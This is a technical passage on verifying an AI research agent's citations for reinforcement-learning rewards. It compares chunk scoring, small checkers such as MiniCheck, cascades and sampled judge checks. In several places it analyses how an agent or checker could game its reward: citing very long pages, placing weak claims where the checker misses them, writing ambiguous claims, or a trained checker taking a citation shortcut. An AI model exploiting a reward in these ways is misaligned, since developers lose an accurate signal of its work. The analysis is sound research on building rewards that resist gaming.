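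A model can reasonably skip claims based on its own knowledge when checking whether they are true, but not when checking citations, because a well-known fact can be missing from the page cited for it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which applies the method to summaries, requires a confidence of 0.995 before skipping the search, but the model still judges any skipped claim without looking at the source.

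### Scoring every chunk and keeping the best

A program can skip retrieval and score the claim against every chunk, accepting the claim if the highest score passes a threshold. This way, no retriever can leave out the supporting chunk. FIZZ does this sentence by sentence with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. When the best sentence isn't enough, it tries again with up to three neighbouring sentences together. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) uses larger chunks, because comparing every sentence of a source with every sentence of a summary takes too many model runs. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) retrieves a few sentences, adds their neighbours, and keeps the highest score among the resulting snippets.

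Scoring every passage requires the verifier to read the whole page once per claim, which is 960,000 tokens for the example report. This is practical only if the verifier is small and needs little compute.

It also gives the verifier many chances to make the same kind of mistake. Take a claim that the page does not support, and let f be the probability that the verifier wrongly accepts it on any one chunk. The verifier rejects the claim on one chunk with probability 1 − f. If errors on different chunks are independent, it rejects the claim on all k chunks with probability (1 − f)^k. A single acceptance is enough for the claim to pass, so the false acceptance rate for the page is

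1 − (1 − f)^k

If the 12,000-token page is split into 24 chunks of 500 tokens and the verifier is wrong on one chunk in fifty (f = 0.02), it approves 1 − 0.98^24, or 38%, of the unsupported claims. With only two retrieved chunks, it would approve 4%. Keeping the rate at 5% over 24 chunks would require an f of about 0.002, and a threshold strict enough for that would also reject more of the supported claims.

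The rate also rises with the length of the page. A 100,000-token PDF has 200 such chunks, for which the formula gives a rate of 98%. An agent trained on this signal could earn reward by citing very long documents, whatever they contain.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Most chunks have nothing to do with the claim, so the verifier will almost always reject the claim when checking it against them. Errors concentrate in the few chunks on the same subject. If the verifier always erred on every chunk of a page at once, the error rate for the page would stay at 2%. The 38% shows how fast errors can accumulate, but a developer needs to measure the actual rate on full pages because it can't be worked out from accuracy on single chunks.

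One test found the opposite overall effect. *Verify with Caution* (2025) ran Bespoke-7B, a model trained to check claims against text, with and without splitting. On documents of more than 500 words, splitting made the model accept fewer claims, both supported and unsupported. Cutting up the evidence evidently prevented more acceptances than the extra chances added.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to offset false acceptances by also searching for contradictions. It compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping chunks of various sizes, then subtracts the highest contradiction score from the highest support score. A chunk that clearly contradicts the claim can cancel a chance match elsewhere. But because the contradiction score is also a maximum, one false contradiction can raise it. If the verifier wrongly detected a contradiction in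 1% of chunks, independently, 27% of claims checked against 31 chunks would have at least one false contradiction.

### Support in several places, or nowhere

Keeping the highest score works only if a single chunk supports the whole claim. Suppose the report states that Norvik Ferries carried twice as many passengers in 2024 as in 2014, and the page gives the 2014 total in its history section and the 2024 total in its results section. The two sections are in different chunks, and neither chunk supports the claim alone, so both score low and the program rejects a claim that the page supports. *Verify with Caution* identifies this as a built-in disadvantage of checkers that split their input.

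Selecting the top k chunks can work here because the judge reads them together, but only if the retriever returns both the 2014 and 2024 figures. The retriever scores each chunk separately against the whole claim, so three chunks about 2024 may all rank above the one that mentions 2014. The scores don't take into account that the 2014 figure is still missing.

Splitting a claim into smaller facts helps when each fact can be true or false separately, as in "Norvik Ferries, founded in 1974, carried 2.4 million passengers", but not when the claim is itself a comparison, such as "twice as many". In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026), a model breaks each claim into facts of at most 25 words, and a small verifier checks each fact against windows of about 420 characters. A large judge model then receives the original claim, the document and the results for each fact.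 This restores the connections between the facts, but the system has to process a long input again.

Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. If the report states that the annual review mentions no accidents, no single passage can establish this, because the claim is true only if no chunk mentions one. The retriever might rank a paragraph about safety training highest and give a low rank to the chunk containing the only sentence about a collision. A program could check each chunk for accidents and reject the claim if it finds any, but the same formula then applies to false rejections. With a 2% error rate on each of 24 chunks, the program would reject 38% of the true claims.

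One exception anywhere on the page can refute a claim that uses "only", "all", "never" or "the largest". A program can detect many of these claims, as well as comparisons across years, by their wording and send them to a judge that reads the whole page. If they are a small minority, most of the report can still be checked against retrieved passages alone, which costs less.

### Tests of chunk size and retriever

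*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters claims before a judge sees them. It tested chunks of 1 to 20 sentences on claims from FEVER, a dataset of statements to check against Wikipedia, with the verifier reading the best five chunks. Results were poor below 5 sentences, unsteady between 8 and 11, and level above 13, so the final system uses 15-sentence chunks. FEVER claims are short and often need only one or two sentences of evidence, so the more complicated claims in a research report may need more context.

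Studies of general retrieval don't agree on one best chunk size. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found almost no difference on average between 64 and 2,048 tokens, but fact-heavy questions did best at 128 and complex scientific ones at 2,048. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) separates searching inside one document from searching a collection. Inside one document, as when a claim already has its page, larger chunks went with better retrieval (correlations of 0.41 to 0.57). Part of that may be automatic, since a larger chunk is more likely to contain the answer. Earlier work reviewed in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) found that the effect of chunk size can reverse between embedding models, so a developer who changes the embedding model should test the chunk size again.

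Retrievers can often miss the section that supports a claim, even within one document. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, and the supporting section is known for some of the claims. Embeddings with a reranker found that section among the top ten passages only 53% of the time, compared with 52.8% for embeddings alone and 49.2% for BM25 with a reranker. Yet when OpenAI's o4-mini judged the claims, its score fell only from 0.988 with the correct section to 0.904 with retrieved passages. Other passages probably contained enough evidence in many cases, so measuring how often a retriever finds the known section can underestimate how well it works.

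Pavlíček and colleagues tested retrieval and judgement separately on 293 claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC. A 9-billion-parameter model judged up to eight passages per claim. In collections of about 50 Wikipedia passages, roughly the number of chunks in a long page, combined retrieval found all the needed evidence for 127 of 128 claims, and the choice of retriever hardly mattered. However, the passages were clean sentences that annotators had already picked out, so they were much easier to search than a fetched web page.

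They then searched all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. On FEVER, BM25 with a reranker found complete evidence for 43 of 66 claims, and combined retrieval found it for 54, but accuracy was 66% with BM25 and 62% with the combination. That difference is too small to show that BM25 is better. Repeating one run with the same input for nearly every claim changed 32 of the 293 verdicts and shifted accuracy on FEVER by four points. Letting the model search again when the evidence seemed insufficient at least doubled the number of calls without a clear gain.

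The full collection reduced accuracy mostly on Wikipedia claims that the annotators had marked as lacking evidence. The judge handled 49 of those 65 claims correctly with the small collections and only 14 with the full one. On claims that did have evidence, it was correct on 101 of 128 with either. The small collections had nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, which made it easy for the judge to withhold a verdict. The full collection supplied passages on the right subject, and the judge usually treated them as conclusive. Some of its verdicts may have been right, because annotators could have missed evidence, and some were "refuted", which a faithfulness reward would count as unsupported anyway. But a page that an agent cites is nearly always about the subject of the claim, so a checker will constantly be given passages that look relevant but don't support the claim. Its test set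 needs many unsupported claims paired with pages on the same subject, because random pages would make the checker look far more accurate than it is.

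## Training a small model to do the checking

A small checker is a model of up to about 8 billion parameters trained only to decide whether a text supports a claim.

There is a strong case for training a small model to check claims. The task is narrow, with one kind of input and two possible answers. Labelled examples are easy to make, because deleting the right sentence from a document turns a supported claim into an unsupported one. The finished model runs on GPUs beside the training job, with no fee per claim, no rate limit and no risk that a provider withdraws the judge halfway through a run. It can answer with a single token and a probability, which avoids the output costs that become significant once a judge reads each page only once.

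### How MiniCheck's synthetic errors work

The best-known small checker is *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). Tang and colleagues had few human-labelled errors to train on, because most such datasets exist only for testing. A common solution is distillation, which trains a small model on outputs or labels from a larger model or a slower pipeline. But distillation still requires realistic examples to label, and those were scarce too, so they had GPT-4 help create the examples from scratch, in two ways.

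The first starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia and writes a document for each:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the passage again with one sentence left out. If a further check finds that the affected fact no longer follows, the new passage becomes an unsupported example.
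5. The program merges the facts in every possible combination to make shorter claims, and labels each one as supported or unsupported by each passage.

One claim describes more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan staying at the Tijuana Stadium, "a structure with a capacity of 3,000". The supporting passage gives an earlier capacity of 1,500 and mentions renovations that doubled it, so the checker has to combine the two. The altered passage keeps the 1,500 but omits the renovations. It no longer supports the full claim, but it still supports the part about the 5,000 people. Because the same passage gets different labels for different claims, the model can't learn to predict the label from the passage alone.

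The check in step 4 is essential because the rewritten passage still supported the claim in 53% of cases, which Tang and colleagues threw out.

The second method starts from about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words. It cuts each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. The method then deletes one sentence at a time from a part, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. The method also compares each summary with the other two parts of the article. These comparisons are harder than random pairings because the text is on the same subject but may not contain the fact.

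The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and trained Flan-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on the combined set. The examples from news articles came last, to bring the model back to human-written text. When three of the researchers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples themselves and settled their disagreements, the automatic labels matched theirs only about 80% of the time, though many of the mismatches were borderline cases. Even so, the model's benchmark score fell from 74.7 to 59.9 without the synthetic data.

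### Matching GPT-4 in 2024

Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets with human labels. Its test set has about 13,000 claims, mostly sentences from language models, each with a document to check it against. The score is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, no matter how few errors the data contains. MiniCheck averaged 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.4% for the best earlier specialised model. A score of 75% means that the false acceptance and false rejection rates average 25%.

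Running the test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck on one RTX A6000 GPU at $0.80 an hour. The claim that MiniCheck matches GPT-4 at 400 times lower cost comes from these figures. MiniCheck's cost also implies a speed of about 12 claims a second.

The comparison with GPT-4 used 2024 prices and one claim per call. Even at those prices, asking GPT-4 about all the sentences of a summary at once cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 on two datasets of summarised conversations, and changed accuracy by less than one point.

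The documents were also short, averaging about 570 words per claim. MiniCheck reads about 500 words at a time, so it splits longer documents at sentence boundaries and keeps the highest score. A 12,000-token page has about 9,000 words, or 18 chunks for every claim. At the benchmark's speed, checking the example report's 80 claims against whole pages would take the GPU about 105 seconds and cost 2.3 cents. Claude Haiku 5.5 could read the same pages once, with the claims grouped, for 2.4 cents plus the cost of generating its verdicts. If each claim were checked against two retrieved chunks of 1,000 tokens instead, MiniCheck would cost about 0.4 cents and Haiku, the cheapest current judge, about 1.6. MiniCheck would then cost about a quarter as much, but a developer would still have to compare their accuracy.

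### Newer checkers and newer judges

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* now lists an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. An early leader on the expanded benchmark was a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck, trained on synthetic data written by Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, reports in *bespoke minicheck* that it scores 77.4% and takes about 200 milliseconds per check. Bespoke Labs' model card, *Bespoke MiniCheck 7B*, attributes much of the improvement to careful selection of the training data as well as to the larger model.

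By November 2026 the best published score was 79.5%, from the model nimble-v4-max. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 79.51% for its own fact-checking engine, effectively a tie. At 27 billion parameters, nimble-v4-max is too large to count as a small checker by the definition above. The table compares it with the 2024 results on five datasets and on the average of the original ten.

| Dataset | What the checker compares | Average document, words | MiniCheck | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max |
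|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite | 1,683 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| ClaimVerify | AI search answers with the pages they cite | 1,841 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Meeting summaries with transcripts | 915 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions with their sources | 506 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| REVEAL | Steps of reasoning with Wikipedia paragraphs | 103 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
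| Average of the original ten | | | 74.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Of the test sets, WiCE and ClaimVerify are the closest to a research agent's citations. MiniCheck scored eight points below GPT-4 on WiCE and seven above it on ClaimVerify, though their averages across all the test sets were similar. WiCE's scores are less certain because it has only 358 test claims. Since 2024, scores have risen by 15 points on WiCE but by only about one point each on ClaimVerify and ExpertQA.

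ExpertQA is relevant here because its questions come from specialists in 32 fields and resemble those people ask research agents. Scores near 60% are little better than guessing, but the data may be part of the reason. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports 78.8 for both MiniCheck and GPT-4o on ExpertQA, while *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 72.9 for MiniCheck and 68.3 for GPT-4o. The papers may use different metrics or select different examples, and either difference could change a score by more than the gap between two models.

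Both papers place MiniCheck close to GPT-4o. Averaged over all 11 datasets in *Verifying the Verifiers*, MiniCheck scores 85.8 and GPT-4o scores 83.7, rising to 88.6 when GPT-4o's prompt includes a few worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, averages only 61.2 without examples, so a model of this size needs special training.

Newer judges now score higher than MiniCheck. On the six datasets in *InFi-Check*, MiniCheck averages 81.4, GPT-4o 78.0, GPT-4.1 84.8 and GPT-5 85.9. GPT-5's lead over MiniCheck is widest on meeting transcripts, where it scores 87.6 to MiniCheck's 77.8. These scores are macro-F1, which weights the two labels equally but isn't interchangeable with balanced accuracy. *InFi-Check* also describes two newer small checkers, ClearCheck, which trains on several tasks at once, and FactCG, which builds its training examples with knowledge graphs.

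### Three thousand claims about people

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a separate test on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies of 100 people. MiniCheck labelled 83.1% correctly and GPT-4o 84.3%, a difference of about 36 claims. Accepting every claim would have been correct for 57.4% of them. An 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, prompted to check claims but not trained to do so, reached 80.3%.

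Tang and colleagues had deliberately left this dataset out of LLM-AggreFact. Its annotators could search for evidence in articles other than the one a checker receives, so some labels are wrong about whether that article supports the claim. These errors lower both scores and may also hide a real difference between the models.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports that MiniCheck's errors included rejecting true, supported claims, especially when they were vague or required extra reasoning. A reward based on MiniCheck's verdicts would favour statements close to the page's wording over sound conclusions drawn from the page.

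The same project shows how much checking a small model can handle. It used MiniCheck to filter training data, with ten biographies for each of 7,207 people. Mistral-7B, one of the models that wrote them, averaged about 63 claims per biography on a separate test set. At that rate, its biographies alone would have needed roughly 4.5 million checks.

### Extracting and checking in one call

MiniCheck still needs one run per claim. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to replace VeriScore's roughly 60 calls with one. The model receives an entire answer and all the evidence for it, then lists the claims, marking each "supported" or "unsupported".

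The small model is distilled from VeriScore, a slower pipeline. VeriScore extracted and labelled the claims in about 9,000 answers, and the small model learned to reproduce these lists of labelled claims. Training took one to two days on four A100 GPUs. The training data began with the search results that VeriScore had retrieved for each claim, then mixed in results retrieved for whole sentences. In use, the model has only the sentence-level results, because the claims don't exist until it has written them.

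With sentence-level evidence, VeriFastScore's scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, reached 0.33 and found no claims in about 29% of the answers. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall. Their average times, 23.0 seconds for VeriFastScore and 104.4 for VeriScore, give a ratio of 4.5, so 6.6 may be an average of the ratios for individual answers.

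The two systems agree less on single claims. Of the claims VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore reproduced 66% with the same label and 17.6% with a different one, and it missed 15%. When both systems found a claim, they disagreed on its label about one time in five. All these figures were measured against VeriScore's outputs, so reproducing one of VeriScore's mistakes counted as a success.

The first author also checked 401 claims against the evidence and found that 8.5% of VeriFastScore's labels were wrong. In about three quarters of those errors, it had accepted an unsupported claim, often because the evidence covered a similar subject at another time or place. VeriScore had marked 41% of claims in the wider test set as unsupported. If the sample had a similar share, VeriFastScore accepted roughly 16% of the unsupported claims and rejected only 3% of the supported ones.

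Two of these results make VeriFastScore risky as a reward. In half of the answers with missing claims, it listed only claims from the last few sentences. An agent could learn to put its weakest statements near the beginning, where they might go unchecked. The 0.80 correlation also comes from answers to many questions by several models. GRPO compares reports by one model on one question, which probably differ less in quality and so are harder to rank.

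Rajendhran and colleagues also tried to predict an answer's score directly, without the list of claims, with reinforcement learning in mind. Accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on the test data, and they abandoned the idea. Their working version still has to write out a full list, which they say makes it less suitable for settings that need fast feedback.

### Checkers that learn to reason

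MiniCheck and VeriFastScore learn by copying labels. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used reinforcement learning instead, so that the checker could find its own way of reasoning. Their 3-billion-parameter models plan, search a fixed collection of text up to three times, reason about the results, and give a label with a list of evidence. The label is "support", "refute" or "not enough info". GRPO trains the checker with the reward

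R = L × v + E + F

L is 2 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. E is the number of evidence items that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. F is 1 if the output follows the required format. The weight v is always 1 when the correct label is "not enough info". For other labels, v is 1 if the model cites all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise.

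Suppose a claim needs items A, B and C, and the model gives the correct label but cites A, B and D. Then v is 0.5 and E is 2/4, so the reward is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, compared with 4 for a perfect answer. Without v, one of the models learned a shortcut, and the share of its answers that cited all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps. A checker trained by reinforcement learning can therefore exploit its reward, as the research agent can.

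The table gives label accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models He and colleagues trained. The imitation column shows the same model after training on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote.

| Dataset | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 | 42.7 | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 62.8 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
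| SciFact | 54.4 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 75.0 |
| HOVER | 62.3 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 73.6 |

Imitation hardly helped, but reinforcement learning improved accuracy on every dataset. The trained model was more accurate than GPT-4o only on EX-FEVER, one of its two training sources (the other was FEVEROUS). On a stricter measure that also requires exactly the right evidence, it beat GPT-4o on four of the five datasets, though GPT-4o had not been trained on this reward or format.

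He and colleagues excluded from training the examples for which GPT-4o gave the wrong label or evidence, about 30% of the total. They trained one version with the evidence already in the prompt, which is closer to checking a cited page, but they tested every version with search. The results therefore don't isolate how well reinforcement learning teaches a model to judge a page it has been given. Reasoning also removes one of MiniCheck's main savings, because the checker has to write out its reasoning instead of a single token.

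### From benchmarks to cited pages

No published work tests any of these checkers on the full checking task that a research agent's reward requires. MiniCheck was tested on the most similar pages, the cited web pages in WiCE and ClaimVerify, but those documents average about 2,300 tokens, a fifth of the length of the example page. VeriFastScore used 4,000 tokens of evidence per answer, drawn from around 186 search snippets. The example report's 20 pages contain 60 times as much text, in long documents with menus, tables and qualifiers far from the statements they qualify, which snippets rarely include.

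*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses live web evidence with a small model, Qwen3-4B. It searches the web, summarises what it finds, searches again if necessary and gives a verdict. It reached 76.4% on AVeriTeC, ahead of earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can work with real web text when a program divides the job into steps. But the task was to decide whether a claim is true, so the system could use any page it found. The earlier systems searched fixed collections of documents, so some of the gain may come from better evidence.

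There is less evidence on technical material. On SciFact, which contains claims from research papers, the reinforcement-learning checker scored nearly 12 points below GPT-4o. ExpertQA covers many specialised fields, but its scores depend heavily on who measured them. Neither dataset tests a checker on a technical report of 50 or 100 pages.

Claims that combine sources are a known gap for MiniCheck. Tang and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't require evidence from widely separated passages or different documents. HOVER does, with claims that draw on two to four Wikipedia subjects. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy on HOVER by only 1.4 points, though the other model, Llama3.2-3B, gained 9.4 points and reached 65.4%. Half of the HOVER test claims are supported, so guessing would score about 50%.

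A developer can rely less on transfer by training the small checker on the pages the agent fetches. A large judge can label claims from early reports in advance. Labelling 14,000 claims, the same number as MiniCheck's synthetic examples, would cost about $51 at the price Han and colleagues paid for GPT-5-mini with groups of up to ten, or half that at batch prices. The small checker would also learn the judge's mistakes, so people should label at least the test set.

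Deleting evidence also works on fetched pages, but a figure from the results section of a long page may reappear in the summary, a table and a caption, and removing one copy leaves the claim supported. After each deletion, a judge therefore has to read the whole remaining page to confirm the new label. The training set also needs examples that keep the figure but delete a distant qualifier, so that the checker learns when a qualifier matters.

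A checker that reads 500 words at a time can't connect a figure with a qualifier 5,000 words away, even with better data. One option is to adapt VeriFastScore's format by giving an 8-billion-parameter model one full page and a numbered list of claims, and having it return only verdicts. Rajendhran and colleagues showed that a model of this size can label about 20 claims against 4,000 tokens in one call. Its accuracy on a 12,000-token page would need a separate test.

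## Using the expensive judge on only some claims

A small checker can handle the claims that are easy for it and leave the rest to a large judge.

Research reports seem well suited to this division. A claim that repeats a founding date from the first line of a page is easy to check, while one that compares figures from two distant sections may need a strong model, so paying the same for both wastes money on the first. The reward is also an average, so in a report with 80 claims, one wrong verdict moves the score by only 0.0125, and a false acceptance cancels out a false rejection. The developer needs a good estimate for the whole report, so some wrong verdicts do little harm as long as they don't all push the score in the same direction or favour some reports over others.

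A cascade chooses claims for the judge by difficulty. Random sampling ignores difficulty and estimates the report's score from a few claims.

### A cascade for research agents

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* checks agents' claims with a cascade. For a claim in the final report, it starts from the cited documents:

1. A program cuts each document into 15-sentence chunks.
2. An embedding model scores the chunks against the claim, and the program drops those with a similarity below 0.4.
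3. A reranker keeps the best five.
4. A small entailment model compares the claim with these chunks. If it predicts support with a confidence above 0.99, the claim counts as supported and checking stops.
5. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general-purpose model, judges every other claim.

A second round checks the claims that fail against everything the agent retrieved, to separate claims that cite the wrong document from claims the agent made up. A faithfulness reward counts both as unsupported, so a training run could skip this round and make fewer judge calls.

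The entailment model settled 261 of 659 claims from FEVER and 111 of 279 from SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims, which saved about 40% of the judge calls on each. The cascade was 94.0% accurate on FEVER, compared with 93.3% for the judge alone, and 86.2% on SciFact-Open, compared with 85.9%. Those differences amount to about five claims and one claim, too few to show that the cascade is better, but there was no visible loss of accuracy.

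On FEVER, the entailment model was 98.5% accurate above the strict 0.99 confidence threshold, but only 86.0% accurate when its confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have settled 54% of the claims instead of 40%, but with about 13 more wrong verdicts. The FEVER results may overstate the model's accuracy, because its full name lists FEVER among its training data. On SciFact-Open, it settled 111 claims and got 11 of them wrong.

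These errors are final because the judge never sees the claims. Let a be the share of unsupported claims that the entailment model accepts, and b the share of the remaining unsupported claims that the judge accepts. The cascade's false acceptance rate is

a + (1 − a) × b

If a is 4% and b is 10%, the cascade accepts 13.6% of unsupported claims. Supported claims also get two chances to be accepted, so the cascade makes at least as many false acceptances as the judge alone and at most as many false rejections. Overall accuracy can stay the same if the increase in false acceptances matches the drop in false rejections. The judge is also prompted to choose "supported" in ambiguous cases, which shifts errors in the same direction. That instruction avoids accusing agents unfairly in a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning it would reward an agent for writing ambiguous claims.

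There is less evidence on real agents' output. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* could not measure how often its verifier found the support for claims in that output, because nobody had labelled the evidence. Two annotators audited 20 agent runs, but they checked other parts of the evaluation system, such as how it splits text into claims, not its verdicts on whether a source supports a claim.

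The savings also depend on how the judge reads. If it receives two 1,000-token chunks per claim, settling 40% of the example report's 80 claims in advance cuts its reading from 160,000 tokens to 96,000. If it reads whole pages with the claims grouped, it can skip a page only when the entailment model settles every claim that cites it. In the earlier example, eight of the 20 pages have one claim each and two have 20 each. If each claim had a 40% chance of being settled, the judge could skip about four pages on average and would still read about 190,000 of the original 240,000 tokens. The cascade saves less here because grouping has already removed most of the reading it is meant to avoid.

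### Errors the judge never sees

A cascade's own records can make it look more accurate than it is. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this on maths problems, where they could compare every answer with a known solution. A small model answered each problem, a verifier accepted or rejected the answer, and a larger model replaced the rejected ones. They then trained the small model on the replacements, hoping it would need fewer of them, but the small model got worse. The system's estimated error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the estimate came from the same verifier that had missed the errors.

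They also varied the size of the model that answered, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but the ones they made were harder to spot. On harder problems, GPT-4.1, a better verifier, accepted only about 5% of wrong answers, but it also rejected some correct ones, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

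Checking maths answers is different from checking citations, and the training result comes from a single run. But the effect of model size is a concern for reinforcement learning, which is supposed to make the agent stronger. An entailment model that catches most unsupported claims early in training may miss more of them later, when the obvious errors are gone, and a developer who measures its accuracy only before training won't notice.

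*Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a more careful way to decide when to trust a cheap judge. Its method estimates each judge's confidence and passes a case to a stronger judge when that confidence is too low to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The resulting verdicts were often more precise than those of the strongest judge used alone. However, the guarantee requires calibration examples that resemble the claims being checked, so a developer would have to recalibrate as the agent's writing changed.

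A simple safeguard is to also send the judge a random sample, perhaps 5%, of the claims the first stage accepts. The judge's verdicts show how often these acceptances are wrong and whether that rate is rising.

### Checking a random sample of claims

Sampling can also replace the cascade. The program picks n of the report's N claims at random, the judge checks only those, and the share it finds supported becomes the reward. If the true share is p, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

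√[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)]

The second factor is there because the report has a finite number of claims, so the estimate becomes exact once the judge has checked them all.

If a report makes 80 claims and 90% of them are supported, checking 20 estimates the supported fraction with a standard error of about 0.06. That would be acceptable for grading a single report. But GRPO uses the differences between reports' scores, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

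| Claims checked | Standard error, one report | Standard error, difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.083 |
| 40 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| 60 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one rollout's report has 74 supported claims out of 80 and another's has 70, a difference of 0.05 in the fraction supported. If the judge checks 20 claims in each, the better report scores higher 62% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and scores lower 18% of the time. For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the judge would have to check 63 of the 80 claims in each report, which saves little.

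GRPO's normalisation makes this worse when the reports in a group are equally good. If all eight have exactly 72 supported claims, full checking gives them equal rewards, so every advantage is zero. Sampling gives them different rewards by chance, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these small differences up to advantages of the usual size. Since the noise isn't biased towards any kind of report, it should mostly slow learning down rather than give the agent a bad habit.

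Sampling also reduces the reading by less than it reduces the number of claims checked. If each of the 20 pages has four claims, a random 20 claims will fall on about 14 pages, so checking a quarter of the claims still means reading 69% of the page text. The program could instead pick five pages at random and check all their claims, which cuts the reading to 25%. But an agent that misreads a page may get several claims from it wrong, so checking claims from the same page provides less information than checking the same number from different pages. If the verdicts on claims from the same page had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise by about a quarter.

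### Correcting a cheap checker with a sample

A better estimate uses both verifiers. The cheap one checks every claim, the judge checks a random sample, and the program uses their disagreements to correct the cheap one's average. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give the estimate as

(1/T) × Σ [G + (H − G) × ξ/π]

The sum is over all T claims. G is the cheap verdict and H is the judge's, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. ξ is 1 if the judge checked the claim and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the program sends the claim to the judge.

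Suppose a small checker accepts 76 of 80 claims. The judge checks each claim with a probability of 0.25 and disagrees once, rejecting a claim that the checker accepted. That disagreement counts as four because the judge checks only one in four claims on average, so the estimated score is (76 − 4)/80, or 0.90. The estimate is correct on average even if the small checker is biased, as long as every claim has some chance of reaching the judge. The cascade above breaks this condition because it never sends confident acceptances to the judge.

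The gain in precision depends on how often the cheap checker and the judge disagree. If they disagree on 5% of claims, having the judge check 20 of 80 gives a standard error of about 0.04, instead of 0.06 from the judge's verdicts alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the cheap checker's verdicts stop helping once their mean squared error gets close to the variance of the judge's verdicts. With 90% of claims supported, that variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the cheap checker has to agree with the judge on more than 91% of claims to help.

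This is a hard test, because a checker that accepted every claim would already agree on 90%. MiniCheck labelled 83% of the biography claims correctly. Those biographies contained far more unsupported claims than this example does, but with a similar error rate here, adding its verdicts to the formula would make the estimate noisier than using the judge's sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the cheap scores by an adjustable weight. A well-chosen weight keeps the estimate from being noisier than one from the judge's sample alone, since a weight of zero ignores the cheap checker.

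The program can also send uncertain claims to the judge more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of sending a claim is proportional to the square root of the cheap checker's expected squared error on it, and that claims above a certain expected error should always go to the judge. If the checker's confidence is well calibrated, a claim it rates 80% likely to be supported should go to the judge about four times as often as one it rates at 99%.

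Rare checks make the reward noisy because each one carries a large weight. If a claim has a 5% chance of reaching the judge and the judge overturns it, that verdict counts for 20 claims and lowers the score of an 80-claim report by 0.25. These jumps average out over thousands of reports, but in a group of eight, one report can score far too low because of which claims happened to be checked.

The method therefore works better for auditing a training run than for scoring each rollout. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) scored every example with a cheap judge and bought expensive labels for only 5%. It ranked models with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, each ranking drew on many prompts, while GRPO has to rank single reports. For developers with more than two verifiers, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how to divide a budget among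 them, shifting from cheap verifiers to more accurate ones as the budget grows.

### Verifiers that learn when to stop

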